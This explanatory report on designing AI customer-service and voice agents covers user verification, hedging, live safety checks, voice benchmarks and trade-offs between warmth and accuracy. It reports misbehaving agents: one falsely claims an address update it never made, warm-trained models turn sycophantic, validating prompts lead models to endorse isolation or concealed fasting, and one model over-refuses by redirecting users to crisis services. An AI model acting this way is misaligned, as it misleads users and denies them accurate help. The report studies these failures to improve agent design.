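Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. People opened at least one source for 26% of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Nearly two-thirds of the answers given after opening a source were still wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

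People also overestimate how much they check. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants opened links for about a third of the AI's answers but reported using what they had read on the linked pages for about two-thirds. One participant treated a link's title as confirmation if it matched the answer. Surveys therefore probably overstate checking. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), about 95% of the 1,000 American chatbot users surveyed reported verifying answers at least some of the time.

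In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record what 199 people looked up while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's style was warm. Consulting another AI predicted better accuracy, but searching the web did not.

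Experience with chatbots may matter too. Bhattacharya and colleagues had 34 people try their agent, which gives counterfactual explanations of heart-disease risk. Of these, 28 correctly identified the reasons for a prediction, 32 found ways to lower the risk, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change.

The 20 people who had used conversational AI before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices. About 65% of the experienced users looked at charts that could help them check the suggestions, compared with 29% of the novices, but both groups trusted the agent about equally. There was no comparison group without the agent, and the researchers saw no hallucinated replies, so the study cannot show whether either group would have rejected bad advice.

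To reject a false answer for a good reason, a person has to suspect it, check it and then act on the result. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their comparison table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. So it is often unclear whether people accept a false answer because they never doubt it or because checking is too much work. A company could help people who never doubt the answer by pointing out the doubtful claim, and help people who find checking too much work by showing the evidence next to the claim.

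### "I'm not sure, but..."

Even readers who never open a link see a hedge at the start of a reply. The 2024 experiment tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. An AI search tool was wrong on half the questions. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure, but..." for one group and "It's unclear, but..." for another. A third group saw the tool's answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

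| | No hedge | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's unclear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge differed significantly from no hedge. It improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the tool (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). People who saw hedged answers still over-relied on the tool. When it was wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI.

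Small changes in an answer's wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance.

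A hedge or confidence label also has to match how likely the answer is to be right. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. In the wrong versions, the chatbot recommended watering a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass to find acceleration, or gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Most participants also saw a randomly assigned sign of high or low confidence.

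People rated the accuracy of answers randomly labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same participants gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the label influenced them about as much as whether the answer was true. When people learned whether the answer had been right, their trust fell more if the chatbot had sounded confident.

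General warnings help even less. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people were better at detecting errors in three kinds of task when they were given descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. A specific, accurate warning such as "I often get refund rules wrong for tickets bought through travel agents" is therefore likely to help a passenger more than "AI can make mistakes".

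### Asking the user a question

Answering an assistant's clarifying questions can make people check its reply less carefully, although agents should often ask them when a request is ambiguous. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person received broke one stated requirement, for example by proposing an installation that would take two weeks.

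| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Opened a source | 46% of replies | 37% of replies |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply with an error | 39% | 52% |

The difference in opening sources was not statistically significant, but the others were. People accepted 60% of replies with an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. If someone chose to install the lock themselves and the reply matched that choice, they may have assumed that the delivery date was right too. The questions did not change people's general trust in the assistant, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

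A different kind of question asks the user to confirm what the agent has understood before it acts. This is deliberate friction, a pause intended to make the user think. To keep such questions to a minimum, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Mistakes*, developed accountability modelling, which estimates where the recorded dialogue state is likely to be wrong:

1. The language model writes the dialogue state, the list of details the user has given.
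2. A small classifier attached to the model estimates, for every possible slot, the probability that it belongs in the list.
3. If a slot in the list has a probability below 0.1, the model probably added it by mistake. If a slot missing from the list has a probability of at least 0.5, the model probably overlooked it.
4. The agent either corrects the list itself or asks the user.

In one example, a user wanted a park in the town centre, but the model recorded only "park". The classifier gave the missing area a probability of 0.81, so the agent could ask, "Do you want a park in the centre?"

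During training, the total loss, which measures the model's errors, is

*L* = *L*(text) + *λ* × *L*(slots)

The first part measures errors in the written list, and the second measures errors in the classifier's estimates. The weight *λ* was usually 0.25. The table gives the share of turns in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got the entire list right on a standard set of test dialogues.

| | Entire list right |
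|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3% |
| With the classifier | 67.1% |
| With the classifier, agent corrects itself | 70.5% |
| With the classifier, user confirms corrections | 70.8% |

GPT-4o mini, which was given the whole conversation, simulated the users who confirmed the corrections. Dey and colleagues argue that real, cooperative users would do at least as well because they know what they want. The results from Zheng and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since people who feel understood may just say yes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find errors, but not that it reduces over-reliance in people.

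Self-correction improved results nearly as much without interrupting anyone, so confirmation is most worthwhile before an action that is hard to undo, despite the delay. The classifier also checks only whether a slot belongs in the list, so it would miss a flight recorded as 11:30 when the passenger said 10:30. The agent should therefore read out the values too, for example, "Shall I cancel your 10:30 flight on Friday?"

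### Wording a reply in text and speech

A good explanation includes facts that the user can check. If a chatbot tells a passenger, "After carefully reviewing your case, I'm unable to offer a refund," the reply sounds considerate but gives the passenger nothing to check. A better reply is, "The limit on our refund page is 24 hours after purchase. You bought this ticket on Tuesday at 18:10, which was 30 hours ago."

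In text, the agent should show the relevant sentence from the refund page beside the claim, with a link to the full page. The excerpt helps people who would not open the link. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who tended to prefer such excerpts. The agent should hedge only the uncertain part of an answer: "You can bring the cello if you buy a second seat, but I'm not sure whether your case will fit."

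These experiments all used written replies, so advice about speech is less certain. A caller cannot open a link during the reply or look back at a number. The agent should therefore name the source, state the one fact that decided the answer and offer to send the page by text message or email. It should state any uncertainty before the answer, because the caller may stop listening once they have heard the answer. To confirm an important choice, it can ask, "Which flight should I cancel, Friday's or Sunday's?", because answering that takes more thought than saying yes.

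### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design conversational agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Providers must make this clear by the start of the conversation. A voice agent can say it in its greeting. The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a form that software can detect.

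Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking rule, but not delaying the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Companies should check the marking deadline in the current version of the Act.

An airline can meet the duty to tell passengers that they are talking to a machine without explaining why the machine refused a refund, and the airline could still give them the wrong refund rule. Duties to explain a decision come from other rules, such as the data-protection law that the EU court applied in its ruling on automated credit checks.

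Disclosure also gives a company limited protection if the answer is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point to the Air Canada case and to courts that have penalised lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations. They conclude that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not merely on whether they warned that it could be wrong.

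## Do the remedies get in each other's way?

A remedy for one problem often makes another worse. Looking up a refund rule and checking a reply for harm both add delay, and training an agent to sound warm can make it less accurate. Designers can avoid part of the delay by running steps at the same time, but other conflicts remain, so a team that improves one measure has to check the others again.

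### How much longer a checked answer takes

The airline's voice agent took 1,160 milliseconds (ms) to start a direct answer. Suppose its designer adds a document search (250 ms), a check on the passenger's words (80 ms) and a check on the first phrase of the reply (100 ms). These times are illustrative. Each design from the third row on keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Design | Reply starts after |
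|---|---|
| No search or checks | 1,160 ms |
| Search and both checks, one after another | 1,590 ms |
| Check on the passenger's words runs during the search | 1,510 ms |
| Check on the first phrase runs during speech synthesis | 1,410 ms |
| Search starts as soon as the passenger pauses | 1,160 ms |

The search and the check on the passenger's words both need only the transcript, so they can start together. The synthesiser and the check on the first phrase can also start together, because both need only the text of that phrase. Synthesis takes 120 ms, so the check finishes before the sound is ready, and the program can discard the sound if the phrase fails.

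The agent already waits 300 ms to make sure the passenger has finished speaking, and it can search during that silence. If the passenger's last words change the question, it has to search again, and the wait goes back to 1,410 ms.

Other steps have to run in order. The model can't answer from a page it has not received, and a program can't check a phrase the model has not written. An agent that checks the whole reply before speaking has to wait until the model finishes writing it. The 120-token explanation of the cello rules takes 1.5 seconds to write, so even with the first two overlaps the passenger would hear nothing for 2.7 seconds. A claim-by-claim check like WikiChat's would take even longer.

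### Words the agent cannot take back

Streaming shortens the wait, but a designer cannot undo what a user has already heard or read, even by deleting text from the screen. The designer can check each phrase before releasing it, check while the agent speaks and cut it off if necessary, or check afterwards.

Holding back phrases for checking adds less delay than it may seem when a language model writes text for a separate speech synthesizer. At ordinary speaking speed, a first phrase of 11 words lasts about 3.2 seconds. A model that writes 80 tokens a second finishes the cello explanation in half that time, so the checker can process the rest before it is spoken. A text agent that displays each token immediately leaves no such time for checking, and a full-duplex model, which generates its speech moment by moment, leaves little.

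Checking only the first phrase of a reply can miss harmful advice that follows. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, found replies that open with a warning and then help with the harmful plan. After a normal weekend of eating, one simulated user wanted to fast for three days and hide the effects at work. The model briefly mentioned the risks, then spent the rest of its reply explaining how to manage the fast and conceal the fatigue.

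GPT-Live uses the second approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), programs check what the user and the model say during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The card's scores rate the model's replies, so they don't measure how much a caller hears before an interruption. If the check lags two seconds behind the voice, the caller hears about seven words, enough for an answer such as "Yes, a couple of drinks is fine."

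GPT-Live has a further difficulty because parts of its safety system rely on separate messages that a server derives from overlapping speech. Uberti and Malkani explain that a message's text, timing and even speaker can change until the person has spoken for long enough. ChatGPT's display uses this provisional version, while the analytics system uses the final one. A safety check based on the provisional version can act sooner but may attribute the caller's words to the agent, while one based on the final version may act only after the harmful sentence has been spoken.

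Checking an answer after it has been given adds no delay and leaves time for a slower, more accurate checker. OpenAI also monitors and reviews GPT-Live conversations in this way to measure how common problems are and to detect abuse. Later checks can prevent the next failure, but they don't protect the current caller unless the agent can still correct itself. An agent that has quoted the wrong refund limit can usually correct it in the next sentence. After bad advice about medicines, the caller may already have hung up, so it is worth delaying those answers until they have been checked.

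### The same tasks in text and in speech

A voice agent has to do everything a text agent does, with less time to respond and a less reliable record of what the user said. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (March 2026) measured the combined effect in *τ-Voice*. They took 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test for text agents, 114 each in retail and telecoms and 50 at an airline. A language model with a synthesised voice played the caller, and at the end of each task a program compared the company's database with the correct result.

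In the clean condition, callers had American accents, didn't interrupt and spoke without background noise. In the realistic condition, they had varied accents, called from noisy places on poor lines, interrupted, coughed and said things like "hold on" to someone else. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The table shows the results for three voice systems, and its last four rows come from the realistic condition.

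| | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok | Gemini Live 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clean speech | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Tasks completed, realistic speech | 35% | 38% | 26% |
| Average time to reply or give way | 0.90 s | 1.15 s | 1.14 s |
| Replied or gave way when it should | 100% | 83% | 69% |
| Interruptions per 100 user turns | 14 | 84 | 21 |
| Ignored coughs, murmurs and asides | 6% | 57% | 54% |

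GPT-Realtime-1.5 was the quickest and always responded, but it also responded to nearly every sound that needed no response. No system was both reliably responsive and good at staying quiet when it should.

Much of the drop from text to clean speech may come from the lack of time to reason. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before it answers, completed 54% of the tasks, close to Grok's 51% in clean speech. Text agents can reason at length before answering, but on a call the caller has to wait in silence while the agent reasons.

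Accents alone lowered Grok's success rate on the retail tasks from 48% to 30% and GPT-Realtime-1.5's from 71% to 60%, but barely affected Gemini's. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real callers would fare. They still suggest that an average success rate can hide poor results for one group of customers.

Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls. The most common obstacle was identifying the caller, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. A check for harmful content would not flag that false claim, but comparing it with the tool log would expose it.

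Voice systems have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that a Grok model with built-in reasoning reached 67% in April 2026, about 79% of what the best text models achieved. When Artificial Analysis ran the same model, it scored only 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, so scores from different testers are hard to compare. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on the newer version of the test. A month later, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reported another change of leader, on a different measure.

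### Does a warmer agent make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations so that they sounded warmer. They told GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend, according to the instructions in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

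The researchers trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than before the training.

| What the user's message contained | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
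| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Warmth reduced accuracy most when users were sad or mistaken, which is when they most need an accurate answer. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely fell, except for the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

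Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without further training, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the average accuracy each model lost on the three tests also used in the earlier study (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA).

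| Points lost after training on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Small DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Warm replies | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, which suggests that much of the loss in these models came from the training itself. But all three models have about 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold control on models with at least 32 billion, and those mostly kept their accuracy. The two results are compatible if small models are easier to damage. For larger models, the cold control is still the better evidence, and it suggests that warmth caused the loss.

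Shi and colleagues also trained models to match their tone to the task: direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm when someone wanted emotional support. This raised the share of replies in which Llama did not agree with the user only from 3.7% to 9.6%, and lowered its score for writing code from 43% to 32%.

Real users often express a feeling and ask a factual question in the same message. When the researchers added emotional sentences to medical questions, the accuracy of Llama without further training fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering the question, a response that protects someone in danger but was a form of over-refusal here.

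A style instruction can also change more than the designer intended. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, gave eight models one-word style instructions and had another model judge the replies. In everyday conversations, six of the eight models gave less professional replies when asked to be friendly. Attempts to restore the professional tone often made the replies less friendly.

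### Does a supportive agent become less safe?

Lalwani and Salam tested how supportive a designer can make an agent before its replies become less safe. They gave six models 80 invented messages about stress, eating and body image, loneliness and substance use. Each message described an unhealthy behaviour and asked the agent to approve of it or help with it. Each model answered every message three times, once with no system prompt, once with a prompt to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and once with a prompt to "strongly validate the user's feelings" in very warm language. GPT-4o scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2.

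| | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing or helping with harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The moderately supportive prompt increased empathy without significantly reducing safety. The strongly validating prompt did not increase empathy any further, and it made everything else worse.

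The stronger prompt told models to validate feelings, but many also endorsed what the user planned to do. When a user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies praised the isolation as independence or strength, and one suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe under all three prompts, while the Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models became much less safe. Because the effect of a system prompt on safety can depend on the model, a designer who changes models has to test the prompt again.

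Every message in this study invited a harmful reply, so the scores don't measure how often a supportive agent would do harm in ordinary use. They also cover only single messages, although agreement can build up over a long conversation.

### Testing all four problems together

Developers often publish separate results that are hard to combine. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to its predecessor 75.7% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* reports that, on difficult prompts from real users, safety scores rose from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour and from 0.89 to 0.96 for self-harm, but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for emotional reliance. The fall was not statistically significant, but a team that looked only at the raters' preferences would not have known to investigate it. OpenAI built the safety test around cases the predecessor had handled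 badly, which favours the newer model.

The results may describe different agents. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 on customer-service tasks with GPT-6 Astra as the background model, at medium reasoning effort. For spoken requests with hesitations and corrections, it used a model called Terra at low effort. A customer who chooses one of these combinations can't assume it will match both results.

LiveKit, which sells software for voice agents, lists pass rates, response times and costs side by side for 100 hotel-reception scenarios. This is useful to a designer, but a single pass rate can still combine failures as different as quoting a false room price and breaching a guest's privacy.

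An airline could run one set of scenarios through its complete agent, including the prompt, the search, the guardrails and the voice. The set should include ordinary questions, callers who are upset or mistaken, harmless requests that sound alarming and dangerous ones. The team would then score the same conversations on five measures:

- **Supported claims:** whether the airline's documents or the tool log back up what the agent said.
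- **Harm:** whether any part of a reply was harmful, even after a safe opening.
- **Over-refusal:** whether the agent declined a harmless request.
- **Slow replies:** whether any reply took more than 2 seconds to start.
- **Users' judgement:** how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

The last measure has to come from real people, because a simulated caller can't show whether a person would believe the agent. For the other measures, the team should check that its scoring separates kindness from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) provides 50 pairs of replies for testing this. The replies in each pair share the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply agrees with the user. A sound measure of sycophancy should score the two replies very differently.

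The next table uses invented figures to compare two designs on 1,000 conversations. Design A has a strongly validating prompt and speaks without checks. Design B has a moderately supportive prompt and speaks each phrase only after its content and sources pass a check.

| Illustrative figures | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim, in 700 ordinary conversations | 84 | 42 |
| Harmful reply, in 100 dangerous conversations | 12 | 4 |
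| Refusal, in 200 harmless but alarming conversations | 6 | 24 |
| Slow reply, in all 1,000 conversations | 40 | 110 |
| Unsupported answers that users accepted | 67 of 84 | 29 of 42 |
| Conversations with none of the first four failures | 870 | 830 |
| Average user rating, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Design A has the higher rating and more conversations without a failure, but it gives three times as many harmful replies and makes unsupported claims in twice as many conversations. The count of failure-free conversations does not reflect this because it gives slow and harmful replies equal weight.

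The team can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each measure before the test. Suppose it sets the limit at 8% of ordinary conversations for unsupported claims and at 5% for each of the other three failures. Design A then fails on unsupported claims and harm, and design B fails on refusals and slow replies. B's delay may be the easiest of these problems to fix, by running its checks during speech synthesis. The team should then repeat the whole test, since even a change meant only to save time can affect what the agent says.

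Dangerous conversations need the largest test samples. An agent that gives a harmful reply in 3% of these conversations still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 conversations.
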